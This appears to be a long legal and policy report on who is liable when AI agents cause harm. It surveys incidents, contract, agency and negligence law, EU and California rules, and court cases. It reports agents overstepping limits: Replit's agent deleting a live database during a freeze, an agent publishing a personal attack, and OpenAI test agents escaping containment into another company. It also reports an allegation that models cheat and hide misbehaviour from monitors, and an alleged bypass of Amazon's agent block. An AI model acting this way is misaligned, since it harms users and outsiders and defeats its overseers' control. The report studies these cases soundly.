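| Case | What the system was allowed to do | What happened | Who was harmed | Who could have stopped it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Send share orders to exchanges | It kept filling completed orders | Knight and some other traders | Knight, with an automatic limit | Penalty and outside review |
| Replit, 2025 | Write code and change a live database | It deleted the database during a freeze | The user | Replit, by keeping the agent off live data | Separate databases and a planning mode |
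| MJ Rathbun, 2026 | Submit code and publish blog posts | It published a personal attack | An outsider | The operator, by approving posts | The agent went offline |
| OpenAI's tests, 2026 | Attempt exercises in isolation | It broke into another company | An outside company | OpenAI, with stronger containment and monitoring | Training paused; new rules for stopping tests |
| Binance, 2026 | Serve staff as an internal AI tool | Hackers used it on the way to a theft | Binance and its customers | Binance, with tighter access | Narrower permissions and audits |

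In each case, the organisation or person running the system could have reduced the danger in advance, which would have helped much more than watching the harm happen. Knight's managers saw the position grow, Yue saw her emails disappear, and Binance detected the theft hours before it ended. These incidents are consistent with the experiments on supervision, and are a reason to use limits that work without human attention.

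The same kind of limit would not have worked in every case. Knight could have caught its fault by comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. Comparing numbers cannot distinguish a blog post about a bug from a personal attack, so someone needed to check MJ Rathbun's posts by reading them. OpenAI's agents present a different difficulty because they got around the controls meant to confine them, whereas Knight's router, though defective, would not have circumvented a spending cap.

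That difference is a good reason for stricter duties on companies that build and test the most capable agents, but a weaker one for new rules on the shop's refund agent. A daily cap, an automatic stop and a regular review of both would transfer from stockbroking to refunds with little change.

### What incident reports cannot show

These cases show that certain failures are possible, but not how common they are. Nobody has published how many times Replit's agent worked on a live database without deleting it. One deletion in a thousand such runs would be a reason to withdraw the product, but one in a hundred million might compare well with human engineers. Binance said it detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, but that figure doesn't show how often people used its AI tool safely.

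Incident reports also leave out successful oversight. If a clerk refuses a bad refund or a programmer rejects a dangerous command, there is usually nothing to report. A collection of failures therefore can't show what share of accidents human approval prevents.

Failures are more likely to become known when the people affected can publicise them. Lemkin and Yue had audiences, and Shambaugh had a blog. A shop whose agent overpaid forty customers by £15 each would probably correct its accounts and tell nobody. In the incidents involving Replit, OpenClaw and OpenAI, the user or the victim made the first public report, rather than the developer.

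Companies also choose how much to reveal and when. In July, AI executives pressed OpenAI for details of the Hugging Face intrusion, but OpenAI gave no date for its report, according to Fortune (2026). It published the full report on 26 August, five weeks after acknowledging its role. The two companies' first accounts had differed materially on how the break-in happened, so anyone who drew technical lessons in July was relying on a disputed account.

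Knight's failure is unusually well documented because a regulator investigated it and published detailed findings, including the number of unread emails. The main evidence about MJ Rathbun is an anonymous statement and the traces on GitHub. The evidence on OpenAI's case falls between the two. OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, independently examined the agents' behaviour.

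### What incident databases add

Public databases make such cases easier to find and compare, and preserve records that might otherwise be lost. The AI Incident Database entry containing *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) keeps a copy of Shambaugh's account and groups six reports under one incident, so that a widely covered story isn't counted six times. The entry's title includes the word "allegedly" when describing the agent's publication of the post, a sensible caution given the doubts about who was behind it.

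The OECD's monitor records potential harm as well as harm that has already occurred. In August 2026 it recorded the launch of a Binance service that lets AI agents trade on users' accounts, because the service had no built-in loss limits (OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026)). Entries like this could help a regulator act before anybody loses money. The monitor also has an entry for AI that prevented harm, the OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026). Because it includes entries like these two, the number of entries doesn't measure how much damage AI has done.

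The monitor's summaries are also AI-generated, and their details need checking. For example, its explanation of the Replit entry refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered the data. The databases are therefore most useful as an index of cases for researchers to read in full. To calculate an accident rate, researchers would also need the number of runs, which only the companies that operate the agents can supply.

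## Legal analysis of who is liable for an agent's acts

A court can order only a person or a company to pay for harm, and it usually identifies who is liable by looking for the decision that led to the harm. When a clerk follows a chatbot's bad advice, the clerk makes the final decision, and a court can ask whether a careful clerk would have made it. When an agent acts on its own output, no person makes that final decision. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes this as a change from tools, which leave a person largely in control, to actors.

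The developer, the deployer and the user of an agent can each deny having chosen its act. For example, the company that built an online shop's refund agent can point out that the shop chose the agent's tools. The shop can reply that it never told the agent to act as it did, and the customer can say they only reported a late parcel. All three may be right, but somebody still chose the model, wrote the instructions and granted the permissions. Most of the doctrines that lawyers apply to agents hold people responsible for those earlier choices.

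How well this works depends on what mistake the agent makes. In one version of the late-parcel example, the shop's policy forbids refunds until the courier confirms a parcel is lost. The agent still promises a customer a full £180 refund for a late coat, and the customer buys another coat elsewhere. In the other version, the shop also prints photographs and stores the pictures customers upload. While handling the complaint, the agent confuses two accounts with the same surname and deletes the family photographs of a woman who never contacted the shop.

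### Whether the promise binds the shop

Contract law mostly judges a promise by what a reasonable person would understand from it, so it matters little that nobody at the shop had the refund in mind.

Every US state except New York has adopted the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' model statute, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Ohio's version, reproduced in Trellis' *Automated transaction*, lets an "electronic agent" form a contract with a person or another electronic agent, even if no individual reviewed what it did. In their official comments, the drafters anticipated that AI might one day let such programs act autonomously, and they left courts free to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

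The Act only stops a contract from failing because no human reviewed it. Ordinary contract law still governs the terms, and an American or English court would also ask what the customer gave in return for the promise. Agreeing to drop the complaint would probably be enough. A customer who gave nothing might instead argue that the shop carelessly misled them into buying a second coat. A Canadian passenger won with this kind of argument against Air Canada, whose chatbot had made a false statement about fares.

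Australia has a similar rule. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the rule does not settle whom the contract binds or within what limits, and that these questions depend on evidence of the arrangement under which the system acted. The shop's records of what it let the agent do could therefore decide the case.

In the EU, the E-Commerce Directive of 2000 requires member states to allow electronic contracts, but it has no general rule for attributing a promise made by an autonomous system. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, explain that national law can attribute the promise to the business that deploys the system. Attribution is also the first principle in the European Law Institute's *Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making*. In *When AI agents and agentic AI go shopping*, the German law firm Härting warns companies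 that they are usually liable if an AI adviser promises a refund.

Hacker and Holweg see two gaps. Member states have different rules on mistakes, which matters more when a system can produce a price that no employee would have typed. If the agent promised £18,000 for the coat, the customer should realise something had gone wrong, and Hacker and Holweg would not have the promise enforced, because it so clearly exceeded the agent's authority. A promise of £180 would give the customer no such warning.

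The other gap is that an AI agent's authority has no clear outer limits. German law stops even a manager with general authority from selling the company's land, but no comparable limits exist for software. Hacker and Holweg want a statutory list of transactions that AI agents may not conclude at all, or may conclude only with extra safeguards. The list might include sales of core assets and commitments above about €1 million.

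One proposal for everyday transactions is an "authority traffic light". A business would choose a standard grade of authority for its agent and display it to people as a colour and to other software as machine-readable data. A shop could state, for example, that its agent may track parcels but not grant refunds, and any refund the agent promised would then be void. A limit that the customer could not have known about would not void the promise.

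This would help most when two companies' agents deal with each other, because software can check a certificate every time. It would help consumers less, because many would not notice the colour or know what it meant, and a business could mark its agent as having no authority while still using it to persuade people to buy. Lawmakers would need to require a prominent warning and stop businesses from disowning promises that they routinely let their agents make.

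The position is less settled when the consumer has an agent too. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, by the Brussels think tank CERRE, says EU law gives little guidance on how the consumer, the trader and the agent's provider should share the loss when a consumer's agent orders the wrong item or makes a payment by mistake. CERRE wants lawmakers to clarify when contracts made through agents are valid. The European Commission's *Innovative technologies and data in contracts* describes the Commission's research into whether contract law needs adapting.

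### Agency law without a legal agent

Agency law applies when one person, the principal, lets another person, the agent, act for them. An agent's promise binds the principal if the principal authorised it, and can also do so if a reasonable outsider would have thought the agent had authority. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a 2025 paper on verifying what agents may do, sets out this second rule, which lawyers call apparent authority. If a shop's AI agent promised a refund that the shop had forbidden, a customer who had written to the shop's official support address would have good reason to trust the reply, unless the refund policy was in plain view.

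Strictly, agency law applies to AI agents only by analogy. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American case law, a computer program cannot be a legal agent and is "at present" an instrument of the person who uses it. Kolt notes that this wording allows for a different rule later and that scholars disagree about whether one is needed.

The customer may even benefit from the software not being a legal agent. A business can sometimes avoid a promise by showing that a human agent exceeded their authority. If the software is only an instrument, the promise is the business's own statement.

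The fact that software is not legally an employee may hurt a woman whose photographs were deleted by a shop's AI agent. An employer is generally liable for harm that an employee carelessly does in the course of the job, even if the employer took every precaution. If a clerk had deleted the photographs, she would only have to prove that the clerk was careless. Because an agent deleted them, she may have to prove that the shop itself was careless, for instance in giving the agent permission to delete files.

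Kolt uses agency law mainly to identify what goes wrong when anyone delegates work, and all four of the problems he discusses could arise at the shop:

- **Hidden information.** The log may show that the agent matched the accounts by surname, while the manager sees only a closed complaint. A human agent must tell the principal about facts that matter, but it is hard to say what a program "knows" or should have known.
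- **Authority.** An instruction to resolve complaints does not say whether the agent may clear out an account. A human agent must interpret instructions reasonably and may have to ask for clarification.
- **Loyalty.** A human agent must not profit secretly from the work or help a competitor. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, but their developers are businesses. An agent might use the shop's confidential data to train its developer's next model.
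- **Delegation.** A human agent normally needs the principal's consent to appoint a subagent, except in an emergency. If the refund agent passed the account to a second agent, the shop might not know that the second agent existed.

These duties could guide the design of agents, but the usual ways of enforcing them do not work on software. Nobody can sue the refund agent, it has no assets to pay damages, and a fine would not deter it because it has no use for money. Kolt adds that bonuses and penalties address a lack of motivation, while many failures come from a lack of competence. Giving the program its own money to protect could create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to prevent.

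Applying agency law too literally could also reward carelessness, because a principal's liability often depends on control, and a company might owe less by controlling its agent less. Kolt suggests asking instead who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. In the photograph example, the shop could have withheld the delete permission, and the software company could have required an exact match between accounts. Resources are a less convincing reason to make someone pay, because a rich model developer may have had no way of knowing that the shop would connect its model to customers' photographs.

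### Negligence and the deleted photographs

To win a negligence claim, the woman would have to show that the shop owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a loss that the law compensates. The duty is the easiest of these to show, because the shop was storing her pictures. She may also have a contract claim, since storing the pictures was part of the service.

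American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand. A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the chance of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

B < P × L

Suppose it would cost the shop £500 a year to have a clerk handle deletions, and that a wrongful deletion would cause a £40,000 loss. If the agent has a 2% chance of making one each year, the expected loss is £800, so the shop should have paid for the clerk. At 1%, the expected loss is £400, and the precaution costs more than it saves. These figures are invented, and a court would in effect have to invent its own, because nobody has published accident rates for agents like this one. Courts treat the formula as a guide and also look at what similar businesses do, which can change quickly when a technology is new. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally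 Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports a warning from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz that what counts as reasonable care now may look negligent once industry standards are firmly established.

The most common objection to applying negligence to agents is that the harm they cause is hard to foresee. *Mind the Gap* argues that an agent's intermediate actions are inherently unforeseeable to its developer, and Kolt questions whether the law should limit liability to foreseeable harm when agents are so unpredictable.

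A company may be liable for an agent's act even if it could not predict that exact act. Courts generally ask whether a party could foresee the kind of harm that occurred, not every step that led to it. A shop that lets software delete files can foresee that the software will one day delete the wrong ones, and the Replit case makes it harder for a company to claim otherwise. The defence that harm was unforeseeable is stronger when an agent does something of a quite different kind, such as leaving a test and breaking into another company, but OpenAI's disclosures have weakened that defence for later developers.

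It is also uncertain how much skill the law should expect of an AI agent. Agency law holds specialists to a higher standard than generalists, which suggests expecting more of an agent built to manage customer records than of a general assistant doing the same job. Kolt warns that well-resourced developers might then avoid building specialised agents, leaving them to companies that make less reliable ones. The risk would be smaller if courts looked at what a developer encouraged customers to use the product for, so that the developer gained no advantage by calling its agent "general".

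Proof may be the woman's biggest practical problem. Agents can keep much fuller records than people do, but the shop and the software company hold the logs. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on tasks that pass through thousands of subagents, where no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions afterward. The shop has only one agent and a handful of tools, so its chain should be straightforward to reconstruct if somebody kept the logs.

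The shop and the software company may have agreed in advance which of them pays. That agreement can bind the two companies, but it does not bind the woman or a regulator.

### Conduct without an intention

Some legal rules depend on what a person intended or knew. If a resentful clerk deleted the photographs on purpose, the clerk might have committed a crime as well as a civil wrong. An agent that deletes them has no intention in the human sense, and the people behind it may have known nothing about it. A rule that requires intention could then leave nobody responsible for conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it.

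*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes two approaches, both familiar from other areas of law. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They could also ignore intentions and ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. Where the law already sets a higher standard, as it does for trustees and others who must put someone else's interests first, using an AI agent should not lower it.

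Their principle is that replacing a person with an AI agent should not reduce anyone's duty of care. This would help the woman with the photographs. If the shop would have to pay for a clerk's careless deletion, it should also have to pay when an agent doing the clerk's job makes the same mistake.

Ayres and Balkin also divide responsibility along the supply chain. One company may train a model, another may adapt it and a third may offer it to users. Each would owe a duty that fits its role. Designers would have to test for risks, build in safeguards and allow for foreseeable misuse, and a warning to users would not excuse an unreasonable design.

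Ayres and Balkin's approach would change how courts treat defamation by AI agents. In the United States, a public figure suing for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because a lower standard might frighten people out of speaking. Ayres and Balkin argue that an AI program has no liberty to protect and cannot feel that fear. In the case of MJ Rathbun's attack on the matplotlib maintainer, a court following their approach would ask whether the operator took reasonable care in setting up and supervising an agent that could publish, even though the operator denied reading the post.

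Liability may discourage speech, because people use AI programs to speak and may publish less if they fear a lawsuit. Ayres and Balkin partly allow for this by keeping ordinary defamation rules, with some qualifications, for a person who prompts a chatbot and publishes the result. But it is hard to tell whether those rules should apply when someone gives an agent detailed instructions for an article and lets it publish without review. Their approach could also make the user of an agent liable for carelessness where someone acting in person would be liable only for deliberate wrongdoing.

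Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, keep more of the existing rules on intention. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular rule. This is more flexible than a general presumption, but a shop would find the result harder to predict.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

Product liability lets a claimant seek compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it might not cover some personal agents.

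Under the Directive, a claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to learn after sale. The Directive sets no failure rate at which an agent counts as defective, so one wrong deletion in a million might not make it defective.

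If the shop and the woman were in the EU, she would claim against the company that built the agent. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, and that may include the model's developer. The shop would not normally be liable under the Directive unless it sold the agent under its own name or substantially modified it. Connecting the agent to a tool that deletes files might count as a substantial modification.

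The Directive compensates only individuals, and only for certain losses:

| What an agent causes | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to private property | Yes, but not damage to the defective product itself |
| Deletion of private family photographs | Yes, though there may be no loss to compensate if she can restore them at no cost |
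| Deletion of files that someone uses partly for work | No |
| A payment to the wrong person, with no other damage | No |
| A leak of personal data, with no other damage | No |

The table shows how poorly the Directive fits the usual work of business agents. It helps the woman with the photographs, but a wedding photographer who lost the same number of pictures would have to rely on another law. It does not cover the loss of the customer who bought a second coat, because that loss is purely financial. It is also unclear how much the woman would recover, because family photographs have little market value and national law decides whether she can claim for distress.

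The new rules on evidence may help claimants most. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

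A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. An agent's unpredictability should not be enough for this defence, because developers already know that agents can delete the wrong data, even if they cannot say when. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce, which matters for agents whose developers regularly replace the model.

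### What remains for national law

The European Commission proposed a companion law for fault-based claims, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Once a claimant had proved fault, courts could in some cases have presumed that the fault caused the system's output. The directive would not have introduced strict liability.

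Without it, national law governs most claims against deployers, most claims for financial loss, and claims by businesses, and national laws differ considerably. French law compensates people quite broadly for losses caused by someone's fault, including financial ones. German law mainly protects listed interests such as health and property, and requires a special reason to compensate purely financial loss. A wedding photographer in France and one in Germany who lost the same files to the same agent could therefore get different results.

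The directive's withdrawal may have made little difference to claimants in the refund case, which is a contract dispute the directive did not cover. The withdrawal matters more when a claimant cannot show which of several companies caused the harm. A business that lost its records could not use the Product Liability Directive's presumptions and would have to rely on whatever help its national courts provide.

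### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the shop were in California, it could not defend itself against the woman's claim by arguing that the agent deleted her photographs autonomously.

AB 316 does not make the shop automatically liable. In a negligence claim, the woman would still have to prove duty, carelessness, causation and loss. In a product liability claim, she would have to prove that a defect or an inadequate warning caused the harm. The shop could still argue that it could not have foreseen the deletion, that something else caused it, or that the software company was at fault.

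The law therefore stops the developer, the deployer and the user from blaming the machine, though they can still blame one another. Software has never been a legal person that could take the blame, but the law is still useful against the argument that an agent's unexpected choice broke the chain of causation between a company's carelessness and the harm. Companies may still argue that the agent's choice was unforeseeable, and courts will have to decide when that argument amounts to the forbidden defence.

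### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

If deployers were strictly liable, the woman would not have to prove that the shop was careless. The shop would also have reason to consider whether it needs an agent that can delete photographs, and not just how carefully to run one. Under negligence law, liability depends mostly on care, so a company that takes reasonable precautions can leave the remaining losses with its victims, however many agents it runs.

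The main objection to strict liability is that it would treat careful and careless companies alike and might deter small businesses from using agents that make fewer mistakes than their staff. Safer agents should produce fewer claims, which partly answers this objection. But a shop that replaced its clerks with software would still be worse off if it were strictly liable for losses that neither a careful clerk nor a careful shop could have avoided. Lawmakers would also have to decide which company should pay, and claimants would still have to prove causation.

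Strict liability could apply only to the most dangerous uses. Farrar describes a scheme that Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of the Berkman Klein Center developed from medieval English animal law. It sorts AI systems by how risky they are and whether anyone is responsible for them. A low-risk system with a clear owner is a Pomeranian, and a high-risk one with an owner is a pit bull, which needs closer regulation. Low-risk systems without an owner are foxes, which people largely tolerate, and high-risk systems that nobody controls are wolves.

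Traditional common law made the keeper of a dangerous wild animal liable without proof of carelessness, so the comparison suggests strict liability for the AI systems it likens to pit bulls. It helps less in deciding which systems those are. The refund agent might be a Pomeranian when it can only read orders and closer to a pit bull once it can delete photographs. Farrar compares OpenAI's July intrusion with the wolves, but the agents had an identifiable owner with money. An owner may be able to pay for harm afterwards even if no one controlled the agent while it was running.

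Victims may recover little from a bankrupt deployer, whatever the form of liability. Compulsory insurance, like that for drivers in many countries, would provide money to compensate them. It could also encourage precautions, since an insurer might charge the shop less if its agent could not delete anything. The law firm Jones Walker notes that Gervais and Nay include insurance, along with regulation and liability, among the practical means of governing AI.

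Insurers would need accident rates to set fair prices, and companies have published few useful ones. Unlike an ordinary car accident, a single fault could lead to thousands of claims at once, because many products depend on the same few models. Premiums could be too high for small shops, or too low to affect anyone's behaviour. Requiring insurance only for agents that can make large payments or irreversible changes would be easier to justify than requiring it for every chatbot with a search tool.

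Insurance also cannot help a victim who does not know whose agent did the damage. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes "orphan" agents whose deployer has died, dissolved or become anonymous, and suggests requiring agents to register before they can transact, so that each is linked to a legally responsible person. Registration could work for payments if banks refused to deal with unregistered agents. It would not have stopped MJ Rathbun, which needed only a blog and a GitHub account to cause harm.

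### Legal personhood

A more radical proposal is to make the agent itself a legal person. It could then own assets, make contracts in its own name and pay damages, much as a company does.

Making the agent a legal person would help the woman with the photographs only if the agent had enough money to compensate her. The shop might give it £100 and leave her to sue the agent. Lawmakers could prevent that by requiring the agent to have capital or insurance, but they could require the shop to carry the same insurance without creating a new legal person. Personhood might even help the shop and the software company avoid liability for the harm.

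Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) presents an institutional objection from a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. The law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers, but all of them have acted through human officeholders whom the authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may act without such an officeholder, and giving the agent legal status does not provide one.

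Gervais and Nay reach a similar conclusion by separating legal status from attribution. A court can attribute an agent's conduct to its developer, deployer or user without deciding whether the agent is a person. This achieves most of what supporters of personhood want without implying that software has rights. Attribution fails when nobody can identify a responsible human, but personhood would not give the agent money to pay damages in that case either.

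*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes designing agents to obey human laws. Such an agent could refuse to delete someone's files without permission, preventing a loss that a court might never fully repair. This design would help less with the forbidden refund, because paying it would break the shop's policy but not the law. Even a law-abiding agent could confuse two customers, so the proposal would not remove the need for compensation.

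### How far existing law is enough

Lawyers are most confident about who is liable for an agent's promises. Härting advises that companies are responsible for contracts their agents conclude, as they are for contracts their employees make, and the American and Australian statutes already address contracts that no human reviewed. The proposals for clearer limits on agents' authority would make transactions more predictable, but the customer who received the £180 promise has a reasonable case without them.

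Ayres and Balkin think familiar standards can also deal with much of the harm outside contracts, as long as courts do not excuse the companies involved for lack of human intention. Hacker and Holweg see no major urgency to add a separate category for agents to the AI Act, partly because the revised Product Liability Directive and ordinary civil liability can remedy harm afterwards. This argument is more convincing for injuries and harm to private data than for financial losses, which the Directive does not cover.

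Others are less satisfied with current law. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees the gaps as especially serious for model developers. In a long supply chain, the developer may be the only company able to correct a fault in the model, but also the furthest from the victim and from the permissions that allowed the fault to cause harm.

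The break-in at Hugging Face is a simpler case because OpenAI was both developer and deployer. Stan finds no clear answer in the law on who is liable when an agent goes rogue, but a negligence claim here would have an obvious defendant and evidence of missed warning signs. Hugging Face could not use the revised Directive, which compensates only individuals, so it would have to prove carelessness. Much of the public evidence for that comes from OpenAI's own report. If a developer published nothing, a victim might have to sue before finding out whether it had a case.

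## Court cases and enforcement actions

Courts have tested very few of these arguments in cases about AI agents. Two of the leading cases concern older kinds of system, a chatbot and a program that screens job applicants. In both, a company tried to avoid responsibility for what its software did.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about flights. It answered that passengers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. The answer linked to another page of the site, which ruled out such refunds after travel. Moffatt flew and claimed the difference, but Air Canada refused to pay.

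In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation over information its chatbot gave. The airline had argued that it was not responsible for that information. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

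The decision does not bind other courts. It also rests on Air Canada's carelessness, and the airline never explained why customers should trust its web page more than its chatbot. A company with records of careful testing might do better. Still, the reasoning did not depend on who acted on the chatbot's answer, so it would also cover the online shop's £180 promise.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

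American laws against job discrimination mainly bind employers, and Mobley had not applied to work for Workday. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let him proceed on the theory that Workday (the company, not its software) was the employers' agent in the legal sense. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated to Workday a traditional part of their job, deciding whom to reject. Lin contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to filter candidates by the employer's own criteria. She dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it discriminated intentionally.

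In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. At the first stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, and at the second she mainly considered whether the applicants' situations were similar enough to handle together.

Mobley's case matters to software companies because a vendor may share a legal duty that its customers thought only they had. The theory depends on statutes that expressly extend an employer's duties to its agents. A customer whose coat arrives late has no such statute to use against the company that built the shop's refund agent. The theory applies equally to a program that ranks CVs by a fixed formula, provided the program does more than apply the employer's own criteria.

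### Amazon v. Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, was the first US appeals court to consider how the federal anti-hacking law applies to agentic AI, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The dispute arose because shoppers wanted an agent to buy things for them on Amazon, and Amazon did not want the agent there.

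Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional "Assistant". According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the Assistant shops on Amazon by taking screenshots of the user's browser and sending them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The browser on the user's computer sends every request to Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

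Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon also alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to bypass it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. No court has made a final finding on that allegation.

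Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under a California law and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a similar federal law from 1986 that punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a protected computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" of a violation and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial. It barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy the data they had collected. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on an earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, and on Amazon's letter demanding that Perplexity stop. The Ninth Circuit suspended her order during the appeal.

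At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a news report on Stockopedia, a site for investors. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

On 4 August 2026 the court lifted the injunction on the ground that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all. "Whoever" in the Act means a person, and the judges held that the Assistant, however advanced, is a tool that the shopper used to reach Amazon. Perplexity had made a similar argument, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals for shopping with an AI browser, and they rejected the California claim for the same reasons.

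The ruling therefore leaves open whether a shopper's permission overrides a shop's refusal. Chesney had treated Amazon's refusal as decisive even though the shoppers had agreed. The appeals judges held only that Perplexity was not the one who needed permission under this law. They wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence, for the Assistant's actions.

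Their test depends mainly on which computer sends the request, and little on where the choices are made. Perplexity's servers decide where the Assistant goes next, but the user's browser sends the resulting request. If a rival ran the same agent on its own servers and made the same purchase for the same customer, Amazon would have the same objection, but Ropes & Gray warn that this design could lead to a different result. Developers now have a reason to keep the browser on the user's machine, whether or not this makes the agent safer.

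In comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that if the shopper is the one who enters the site, Amazon might sue the shopper. The judges noted in a footnote that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service. Few customers read those terms, and fewer would expect to breach them by using a shopping assistant. Goldman also expects courts to look more closely at how much a provider helps its users. He thinks a provider that helps too much will become the responsible party, though it is not yet clear how much is too much.

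Digital rights groups had urged the court to reject Amazon's reading. The Electronic Frontier Foundation called the result correct both legally and technically. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to the legal site FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

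Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon has since shifted towards contract law in an amended complaint filed on 21 September. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation is unproven, but the ruling depended on how Comet works "on the record before us", so different technical facts could reopen the hacking claim.

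The older case *hiQ v. LinkedIn* suggests why a contract claim may work better for Amazon. The Ninth Circuit held that collecting public data from LinkedIn did not count as access without authorisation. LinkedIn then won on its user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent ban, as Ropes & Gray note. hiQ had used fake profiles, which made the breach easier to prove.

Amazon can also block agents, which is faster than suing. The weekend before it filed the new complaint, it began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse. Users saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" had broken the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta maintains that the agent cannot see passwords. A site can block an agent only if it can recognise it, which is why Perplexity's refusal to label its traffic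 mattered.

### California v. OpenAI

California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in is at a much earlier stage. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September 2026, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) names the defendants as the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The complaint's claims are still allegations, but OpenAI has confirmed that its agents got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems.

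The first of Bonta's two legal claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI promised safety while it built models that cheat, hide misbehaviour from monitors and attack outsiders. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

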